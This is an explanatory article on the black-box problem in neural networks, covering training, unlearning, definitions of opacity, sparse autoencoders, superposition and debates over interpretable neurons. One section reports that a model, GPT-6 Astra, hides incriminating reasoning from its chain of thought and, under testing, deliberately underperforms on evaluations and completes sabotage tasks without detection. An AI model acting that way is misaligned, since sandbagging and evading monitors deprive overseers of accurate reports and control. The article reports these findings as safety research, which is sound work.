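# The Black-Box Problem in Large Neural Networks: Opacity, Forgetting and the Limits of Testing

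## What a neural network stores and what makes it a black box

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by correcting the network's mistakes on a very large number of examples. Developers make the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude this way. This leads to the black-box problem, in which a developer can look up every number in the finished network and still be unable to explain why it gives a particular answer or list the information it stores.

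### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network is made of neurons, small calculations named for their loose likeness to brain cells. A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, whose output is called the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Weights (also called parameters) stay the same while the network is in use, but activations are computed afresh for each input. For example, a network that labels photographs uses the same weights for a cat and a lorry, but the two photographs produce different activations.

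Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of the previous one. In an image network, the first layers may respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper ones to faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Training produces these responses without anyone programming them.

Most leading models today have a design called the transformer. It cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and keeps a long list of activations for each. Every layer then makes two additions to that list. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward part) is an ordinary block of neurons that works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks,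 write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ denotes the activations after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ denotes the activations after attention's output has been added. The model uses the final layer's activations to compute a score for every possible next token.

### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula measures the error. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight a little in the helpful direction:

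new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A single neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.25 and inputs 4 and 2 outputs 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is 0.25, and its slopes with respect to the two weights are −4 and −2. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the weights become 0.54 and −0.23, the output rises to 1.70, and the error falls to 0.09. The new weights do not record which example changed them. Training a large model repeats this step with billions of weights, on batches of examples.

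Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they expose it to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. According to the Safety Report, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a chosen collection of data, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, rewards make the model more likely to produce outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, as with mathematics and code. Developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specification.

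The weights may change again after release. Many developers keep a model current by continual fine-tuning, so they don't have to repeat pre-training. This is a form of continual learning, in which a model trains on new material in sequence without starting over. Engineers can also connect a model to an outside database of recent facts, which doesn't change the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given time, and a developer may replace one checkpoint with another without changing the product's name.

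### Why a fact has no row of its own

A company with a customer database can list the entries, delete the one for a given person, and check that it is gone and the others are unchanged. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that engineers can treat training data this way, because the examples are still separate, but not a trained model. To be sure that a record has no influence on the weights, they generally have to remove it from the data and retrain the model, wholly or in part. Full retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, and it may not achieve what the person requesting it wants. A model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman could still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because it generalises from the rest of its training data.

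European data protection law lets individuals demand the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a record from storage does not remove its influence on a model that has already trained on it (*Memory Undone*, 2026). *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) attributes this difficulty to training, which combines the details of individual examples and the general features they share into one fixed set of weights. It proposes storing the details of each example in a separate memory from the start, so that the model can forget them when the example's key is deleted.

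A simple piece of mathematics shows how many facts can occupy the same weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a line of work, with roots in the 1980s, that treats a block of weights as an associative memory. Let one list of numbers, the key k, stand for the subject of a fact, and another, u, for the answer. Storing n facts then means adding up n tables of products:

W = u₁k₁ᵀ + u₂k₂ᵀ + … + uₙkₙᵀ

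Multiplying W by one fact's key returns that fact's answer, plus a share of every other answer in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the first. If the keys are nearly at right angles, the overlaps are small and recall works. But each cell of W is a sum over all n facts. Someone who knew a fact's key and answer exactly could subtract that fact's term, but a developer who inspects a trained model has only the sum.

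*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a memory of this type for its main analysis, but adds in an appendix that actual transformers store facts across several attention and MLP components, which may read from different layers. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different weights under different tasks, so a researcher who has found the weights for a fact in one task may not have found those used in another. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, however, also reviews experiments that altered activations inside models and traced much of the recall of facts about a subject to the MLPs in the middle layers. These findings narrow the search considerably, but they do not provide a list of the stored facts.

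A model's numerical weights can store facts in readable rows. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights of small question-answering models directly, without gradient descent. One of them sorts 361,150 words into 3,368 concepts and compares each question and its possible answers with a fact table of 4,288 rows. Adding, changing or removing a row alters only the predictions that depend on it. But the table has only 29,502 non-zero entries, and its success is weak evidence that a large general model could be written the same way.

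### What opacity means

Researchers can read and alter any internal state of an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain. Barez and colleagues point this out, but they also describe the developers' position as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Søgaard notes in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that every arithmetic step from input to output is also explicit, and that somebody could, in theory, print them all out.

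A complete record of a network's multiplications would explain very little. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and that it is hard to see how anyone would recognise temperature or turbulence in it. The record of multiplications likewise leaves out the patterns a person could use to state a reason.

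Humphreys's influential definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter for knowing whether the result is sound. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The first kind of opacity can end, and Humphreys accepts that it would disappear for some simulations if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations that computers now solve numerically.

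Whether a neural network is opaque in the first way or the second depends on which elements count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, no one will ever know them all. If a manageable set of larger patterns is enough, the opacity may be due to the current state of research. The definition does not specify which elements are relevant, and much of the disagreement about how far people can understand networks depends on that choice.

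Burrell (2016), whom Søgaard quotes, approaches the matter from the side of the person who receives a decision. Someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected rarely has any concrete sense of how or why the inputs led to that result. This is a fair description of the applicant's situation, but it would fit a very simple program too, if the bank kept the program to itself. Søgaard therefore asks what experts can say when they have the network in front of them, and defines two kinds of opacity:

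- A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot, by inspecting it, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input.
- A network is training-opaque when experts cannot, by inspecting it, say how in general its training data produced its weights.

A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms who had the disease. The words "in general" matter in both definitions because explaining one answer well does not make the whole network transparent.

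Søgaard attributes inference-opacity to the size of a network. Training-opacity comes from learning from small batches of data in sequence, and it can affect a network of any size. Suppose the neuron with two weights also learns from a second example, with inputs 3 and 1 and a correct answer of 1. If this example follows the first, the weights end at about 0.517 and −0.238; in the reverse order, they end at about 0.531 and −0.232. Even though the neuron's computation is easy to follow, nobody could work out the examples or their order from the final weights.

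Conversely, random starting weights could in theory match those of a fully trained model by extraordinary luck. That network would be exactly as hard to interpret as the trained one, although no data had shaped it. A complete record of training would in principle remove training-opacity, but it would have to include every change to every weight.

Søgaard also doubts that networks deserve their reputation as black boxes when the alternative is a human being. A doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows may diagnose the next patient partly by his eyebrows without being aware of it. Her own account of her reasons is unreliable, no scanner can recover the computation in her brain, and she may have forgotten the earlier patients. The network is much easier to inspect. This is a good reply to anyone who would choose the doctor for the sake of transparency. It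 is less help to the people responsible for the network, who can inspect it but still cannot tell whether eyebrows affect its diagnoses.

### Secrecy is a different problem

Companies also withhold information, and the public debate often confuses this secrecy with opacity. *Opacity* (2021), a book chapter on decisions by computer programs, distinguishes the cases by their remedies. If a firm keeps a program secret to protect its commercial interests, a disclosure order will make it available for inspection. If a program is too complex for lay people, an expert can explain it. Some machine-learning systems remain difficult or impossible to explain to humans even with disclosure and expert help.

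Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. The Safety Report finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and deploy most of the advanced models, especially those used only internally, though it grants that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download it and read every number in it, but leaves its inference-opacity unchanged. By contrast, a five-term credit formula that a bank refuses to publish is secret but easy to understand.

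Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "black box", which engineers also use to describe a type of access. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access may also inspect and alter the weights and activations. A regulator can order a company to grant white-box access, but not to provide an explanation it doesn't have. Secrecy still makes opacity harder to reduce because, as Barez and colleagues note, research into a model's mechanisms requires its activations and the ability to intervene on them, and outsiders often have neither.

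A developer with full white-box access still faces three questions. First, why is a network so hard to understand when every number in it is visible? Second, what does an update remove, given that new training adjusts the same weights that store what the network learned earlier? In the two-weight neuron, training on the second example pulls the output for the first from 1.70 back to 1.59, and in large models the loss can be severe enough that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Third, what can testing establish about such a model when nobody has a list of what it had learned?

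## Why larger networks are harder to read

Older machine-learning models, such as spam filters, had hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers, while a modern language model has billions. The claim that networks become more opaque as they grow could mean that nobody can keep track of everything in a large network, that breaking it into understandable parts takes more work, that each part is harder to interpret, or that less of the model's reasoning appears in text that people can read. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

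### A test for the source of opacity

Søgaard lists five properties that writers have blamed for the opacity of networks:

- Size: a network has a very large number of weights.
- Continuity: it computes with continuous values instead of separate symbols.
- Nonlinearity: its output does not change in fixed proportion to its input.
- Instrumentality: its inner neurons stand for nothing that anyone defined in advance.
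- Incrementality: it learns from small batches of data, in a particular order.

To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a small model that people can understand and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because another property may be enough to keep the network opaque. In the same way, a book with a difficult subject and long sentences may stay difficult after an editor shortens the sentences.

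Decision trees and naive Bayes serve as starting points. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else questions. In one of Søgaard's examples, the tree labels red cylinders and blue boxes "1", and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". Naive Bayes estimates from the training data how likely each feature of an input is under each label, then multiplies these probabilities as though the features were independent.

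Such models can remain readable despite continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality. Naive Bayes computes with continuous probabilities. The tree for boxes and cylinders is nonlinear, since redness counts towards "1" for a cylinder and towards "0" for a box. A tree that tests an instrumental quantity, such as an object's mass (a combination of its volume and density), can still be easy to follow.

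Size can make a model's decisions hard to follow even when each parameter is easy to read. A Naive Bayes model treats each feature separately, so a reader could go through a million parameters one by one. Søgaard gives the example of classifying film reviews. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" explains the verdict. A very long review may contain hundreds of each, and there may be no short list of words that explains the verdict. Nobody can keep that many words in short-term memory, so the model is inference-opaque.

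The same million-parameter model is not training-opaque, because each parameter reflects a frequency in the whole training set that anyone with the data can work out. Training-opacity comes instead from incremental learning, as in the two-weight neuron whose final weights depended on the order of its examples. ID4 and ID5, which grow decision trees incrementally, also lead to training-opacity. ID5R learns incrementally too, but it guarantees the same tree whatever the order of the examples, and Søgaard accepts that it avoids training-opacity.

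The larger a network is, the more storage it takes to keep a full record of how training changed it. For a model with a billion weights trained on a million batches of data, recording every weight after every batch would produce a thousand trillion numbers.

The argument about size is convincing for the film reviews, but it depends more on how many parts affect one answer than on how many there are in total. A balanced decision tree with 1,048,576 endings has only 20 yes-or-no questions on the path to each one, so a person can read off the reason for any answer in a minute. Søgaard's definition concerns why a model behaves as it does in general, and nobody could survey a million endings at once. Even so, a particular answer from the tree is much easier to explain than one from a network in which a vast number of weights contribute to every answer.

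Søgaard argues that size is sufficient for inference-opacity, but this does not establish that the larger of two opaque networks is harder to understand. People cannot survey a billion weights any more than a trillion, so the argument applies equally to both. Søgaard also does not prove that size is the only source of inference-opacity. No small inference-opaque model has turned up in the literature, and from this Søgaard draws the "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exists.

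A smaller description of a large network might make it easier to read. Søgaard compares this with summarising a novel, where a shorter summary is easier to take in but leaves out more. Deleting weights does not shrink a network nearly enough to make it readable. Some methods remove 19 out of every 20 weights with only a small loss of performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

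### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders summarise a network's activations instead of its weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a few active features, ideally ones that a person can name. Researchers want such features partly because single neurons often appear to respond to several unrelated things. The procedure has five steps:

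1. Researchers run text through the model they are studying, called the subject model, and record the activations at one layer as a list x of d numbers.
2. An encoder turns x into n scores, called latents, where n is usually much larger than d. It sets most of them to zero.
3. A decoder has a direction, itself a list of d numbers, for every latent. It multiplies each active latent's direction by its score and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.
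4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring x̂ closer to x while keeping few latents active.
5. Researchers look at the passages that activate a latent and try to say what they have in common.

In the basic version, the encoder, the decoder and the quantity that training minimises are:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z is the list of latents, and the W and b terms are the autoencoder's weights. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the latents, and λ sets how heavily. This trade-off resembles Søgaard's balance between a faithful summary and a short one. A later version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

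Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 4.2, and the autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a latent's direction and adding the results gives the three latents scores of 3, 4.2 and 5.16. If the autoencoder keeps only the largest score, it reconstructs the activations as 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13), with a squared error of 0.014. Using the direction (0, 1) alone would give a squared error of 9. If the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to a recognisable concept, the third latent represents something that neither neuron represents alone.

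A plausible explanation of a feature can be wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature activates on every use of "stop", even though this included many cases where it does not activate. This kind of mistake becomes more serious in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific.

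### What it costs to decompose a larger model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how the difficulty of decomposing a model changes with its size. They used a series of increasingly large models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4, and allowed the autoencoder 32 active latents at a time. The larger models needed more latents for the same reconstruction error, and each doubling of the autoencoder's size reduced the error by a smaller proportion.

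Their fitted formula for GPT-4 itself gives an idea of the numbers. With 32 active latents, it works out at roughly:

error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. Doubling the number of latents n cuts the first term by about 11%, and halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents. The second term stays at 0.20 however large the autoencoder becomes. For the largest autoencoder in the study, with 16 million latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.30, most of it from the second term.

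One common measure can make such an autoencoder look better than it is. It replaces the model's activations with the reconstruction and compares the damage with that of setting all the activations to zero. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2% on this measure, but zeroing the activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues prefer to compare GPT-4, with the reconstruction in place, to a language model that predicts text equally well. Training that model would take 10% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4.

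These results support the claim that an equally accurate decomposition requires a larger autoencoder for a larger model, at least for this method and family of models. They are weaker evidence that larger models are harder to understand. A larger model may represent more concepts at once, in which case a fixed limit of 32 active latents puts it at a disadvantage. A decomposition can also be accurate without being informative. In theory, an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign one to every possible activation and reconstruct each activation perfectly from that single latent, without revealing any structure.

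Part of the difficulty came from the training methods of the time. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in some experiments were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. In an earlier autoencoder by another team, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. Gao and colleagues changed the starting weights and added a loss term that makes dead latents active again, and only 7% of the latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

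### The part that stays unexplained

The constant in the formula suggests that some of a model's activity doesn't fit into a short list of features, however long the dictionary is. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this remainder in two of Google's Gemma 2 models (about 2 and 9 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activations and tried to predict the difference.

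Much of the error was surprisingly predictable. A simple linear formula using the original activations accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, but only 15% to 72% of the variation in its direction. Larger autoencoders also mostly performed poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then split the error into a part that a linear formula can predict and a part it cannot. The linear part shrank as autoencoders grew, which fits the idea that it contains features they had not yet learned. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant at a given number of active latents, even across autoencoders whose sizes differed by several orders of magnitude. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well, and their features were harder to interpret. Leaving the nonlinear part out of the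 activations made the model's predictions worse, in proportion to the size of that part.

If the trend continues beyond the sizes tested, a larger dictionary may never remove the unexplained remainder, although a different method may do better. Using the output of autoencoders at earlier points in the network noticeably reduced the nonlinear error, while choosing the active latents more carefully hardly helped. The experiments varied the size of the autoencoder, so they are not evidence that the unexplained share increases with the size of the model.

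More recent work has also raised doubts about the features themselves. Barez and colleagues list failure modes in their 2026 survey, including duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. If two autoencoders divide the same activations differently, a researcher can't treat either set of features as the definitive list of the model's parts.

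### Pairs, paths and circuits

Even a complete list of features would not explain a network's answer, because features affect one another. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A set of n parts forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 parts form 499,500 pairs and 10,000 parts form almost 50 million. The 16 million latents of the GPT-4 autoencoder form about 128 trillion pairs.

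The number of paths grows even faster. A path goes through one neuron in each layer, so a network with L layers of m neurons has m^L paths. With 1,000 neurons per layer, there are a billion paths through three layers and a billion billion through six. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of activations, so information can also bypass a layer. Counting only the MLP neurons, this raises the number of paths to (m + 1)^L.

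Thresholds create further cases. In Søgaard's example of two rules, the first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30. If the result is above 15, the second multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Otherwise, each rule leaves its input unchanged. Together they leave x unchanged up to 15, turn it into 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and turn it into 12x + 19 above 30. This chain is easy to follow, and Søgaard's point is that only a long one becomes opaque. But each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations, though many may never occur.

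A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Each added part also doubles the number of subsets to search for circuits, so a network with n parts has 2^n subsets. A computer that tested a million subsets per second would need about 36 years to test them all for 50 parts and more than 36,000 years for 60.

Researchers need shortcuts, but these can miss parts that matter. One shortcut is to disable each part in turn and keep those whose absence changes the behaviour. This takes only one test per part, but it fails if two parts can each do the same job. Disabling either one changes nothing, so the researcher discards both, although the behaviour depends on having at least one of them. Testing every pair would solve this case but take many more tests, and it would still miss a job that any of three parts can do.

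Size also makes it hard to tell whether two networks compute the same function. Ten neurons in one layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and the network's output is the same for all of them as long as each neuron keeps its connections. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if their weights look very different.

These counts are upper limits, and the number of interactions that matter for one answer may be far smaller. If an autoencoder has 32 active latents at a given token, they form only 496 pairs. A large network has too many interactions to check them all, but the difficulty of finding a particular circuit depends on how training has arranged the parts. A behaviour that uses a few parts of a huge network may be easier to trace than one spread across all of a small network.

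### Human tests of single units

The parts of a larger network might be clearer, because a network with more neurons has less need to use one neuron for several concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether this happens in nine image-recognition networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million weights, and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, had 89 million. The training data ranged from 1 million to 400 million images.

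More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units (single neurons or comparable channels). In each task, participants had to identify which of two photographs activated a unit strongly and which activated it weakly. Reference images, either real photographs or synthetic images generated for the purpose, showed what did and did not activate the unit. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

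Participants scored about 80% for every network when given real photographs as references, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Synthetic images helped less for every network tested with them. Training the same design on far more data did not make its units easier to interpret either.

The experiment didn't show an improvement, but that doesn't establish a decline. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, scored worse than GoogLeNet, and that scores with synthetic images fell as networks became more accurate. They take this as a hint of a regression. But the newer networks differ from GoogLeNet in architecture as well as size, so the experiment doesn't show that scale caused the drop.

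The 80% also comes from the easiest version of the task, which used the images that activated each unit most and least. Scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme images. The largest network in the study is far smaller than a language model with billions of weights, so the result may not apply to such models.

### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can monitor this text without looking inside the model. The text is convenient but gives an incomplete view of the computation, and it has become less informative in recent models.

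*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations and carry out some sabotage tasks without being detected.

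Anthropic found that a model can solve more problems without written steps, while OpenAI found that a model can better control the steps it writes. This control has limits. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, also reports that the model cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

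This kind of opacity is plausibly linked to size. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through every layer once, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take before it writes something, and a deeper network can take more. But a model can also gain steps without extra weights by running the same layers several times, a technique usually called recurrent depth. Astra uses recurrent depth, according to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. OpenAI maintains that the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to the technique, but the commentary expresses doubt about this.

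Both companies' findings support the claim that newer and more capable models reveal less in their written reasoning. Neither company compared a small and a large version of the same model, so the findings don't show whether size is the cause.

Reasoning steps that a model doesn't write out are still present in its activations, and researchers can sometimes read them. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes the Jacobian Lens, an Anthropic method that links patterns in the activations to words. In one experiment, while Claude was working out a number of legs, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they suppressed the whole set of such patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer make inferences in several steps. Claude therefore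 uses these patterns for some of the reasoning that a written chain of thought would otherwise show.

Better tools of this kind are the main reply to the claim that opacity must increase with size. Søgaard's argument relies on the limits of human memory, which stay the same as networks grow, but automated tools can scale with the networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the language model under study to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. A more capable model therefore provides a more capable interpreter. On their tests, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they studied.

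The training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true or understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. The interpreter also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it is just as inference-opaque. Automation greatly reduces the work of reading a large network, but people still have to check whether the explanations are correct.

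Better tools may also fail to keep up with the models. Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models scale. Bensinger similarly quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying at Astra's launch that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder". Both statements compare understanding with capability, so researchers could know far more about a new model's mechanisms than they knew about an older one's and still be able to explain a smaller share of what it does.

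## Whether single neurons can be understood

Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely because they had given up on interpreting individual neurons. Many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, each responding to several unrelated things. After studying a small language model with a single layer, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata, who had helped establish this view, rejected it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers can now understand most neurons, and that much of the apparent disorder came from poor tools and a misreading of the early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

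### Three concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in the online Transformer Circuits Thread in September 2022, Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to follow exactly how polysemantic neurons arise.

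Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network needs to represent three concepts: cats, cars and taxes. It can give each concept its own pair of activations, so that the three pairs point in directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tax = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching component of the concept's direction and adding the results, as the sparse autoencoder did for its latents. If an input contains only a cat, the activations are (1, 0), which gives a score of 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the other concepts. A ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, so the later layer correctly detects only the cat.

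The concepts interfere with each other when more than one is present. A cat and a car together produce activations of (0.5, 0.87), which give scores of 0.5 for "cat", 0.5 for "car" and −1 for "tax". The later layer still detects the right two concepts, but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out to (0, 0) and the later layer detects none of them.

Interference does little harm when concepts are rare, because they seldom appear together. If each of the three concepts appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, the figure is 57%. A network that has to recognise thousands of rarely mentioned people and places could therefore gain a lot from superposition.

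Adding more concepts makes the interference worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons. If the concepts' directions are evenly spaced, they are 72 degrees apart, and each concept adds 0.31 to the scores of its two neighbours even when it appears alone. Larger layers have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles. The same article describes an Anthropic experiment in which a network with 30 neurons had to represent 400 features.

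Single neurons are hard to interpret because the directions can point almost anywhere. Turning all three directions in the first example by 30 degrees leaves the angles between them unchanged, so every score stays the same. But the second neuron's activation is now 0.5 for cats and 0.5 for cars. A researcher who collected the images that activate it would find cats and cars and wonder what they have in common, but the neuron responds to both only because of an arbitrary choice of angle. If real networks work like this, researchers have to undo the overlap before studying them, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

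*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though the concepts don't interfere with each other and there are enough neurons for both.

A computation can sometimes be understood even when its features share neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes that a network computing logical rules gives each feature a code spread across several neurons. These codes overlap, so the computation looks inscrutable, but the paper shows how to decipher it from the pattern of positive and negative weights.

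### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014 also called GoogLeNet. It responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

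The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. The V shape accounts for these responses, but the label "cats and cars" does not. This matters because almost any two things have something in common, so the V shape would be a weak explanation if it covered only cats and cars. According to Head Topics, a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The new label therefore explains why the neuron responds to both, but it may not predict how strongly a given image activates the neuron.

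*Zoom In* also contained a circuit that seemed to show superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the circuit's discoverers assumed that later neurons recovered the car from that combination. The overlapping storage in the three-concept example is likewise useless unless a later layer computes the scores. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron in InceptionV1 reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

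Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1's last layer are stronger evidence. In the original network, almost none of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He found that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. Since the network's size hadn't changed, a shortage of neurons cannot by itself explain why the original neurons were hard to interpret. However, the result comes from one small image network and relies on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

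He proposes that most of the remaining mixtures arise through recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its response during training from one pattern to a related one, and from there to another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition, by contrast, groups things because they are unrelated and rarely occur together.

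Some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs turn out to follow a simpler pattern. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. The strings contained "pr" words when decoded, and the Bengali fitted the same pattern when translated.

A chain of small steps can also connect things that have very little in common. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" could not predict that it would respond to "do it yourself". A neuron's history may therefore explain its mixture of meanings without making the mixture easier to use. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according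 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, that last group would contain 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

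A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A neuron with a ReLU never has a negative activation, but many current language models use a different design that multiplies two sums:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smoother version of the ReLU. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs have opposite effects on later layers, so Cammarata counts them separately.

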